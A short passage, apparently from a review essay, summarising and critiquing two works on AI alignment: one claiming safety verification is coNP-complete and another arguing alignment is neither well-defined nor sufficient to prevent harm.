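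*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "no" has short evidence that a program can check. A single harmful response, for example, is short evidence that a system isn't safe. The paper concludes that developers must either limit what their systems can do or accept some risk. But even if the proof is correct, a program that settled such questions wouldn't need common sense or the ability to hold a conversation, so the result has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. The result also concerns the hardest cases, and people can check some systems completely, such as Yampolskiy's example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

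Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment is a single well-defined problem, because people don't have a stable and identifiable set of values for a machine to match. He also argues that aligning each system separately wouldn't necessarily prevent harm, since much of the danger comes from how people and machines affect one another. Mallery's trading programs from the 1980s are a modest example. Each presumably did what its owner wanted, but together they could still push prices too far, even though nobody had to solve an AI-complete problem to build them.
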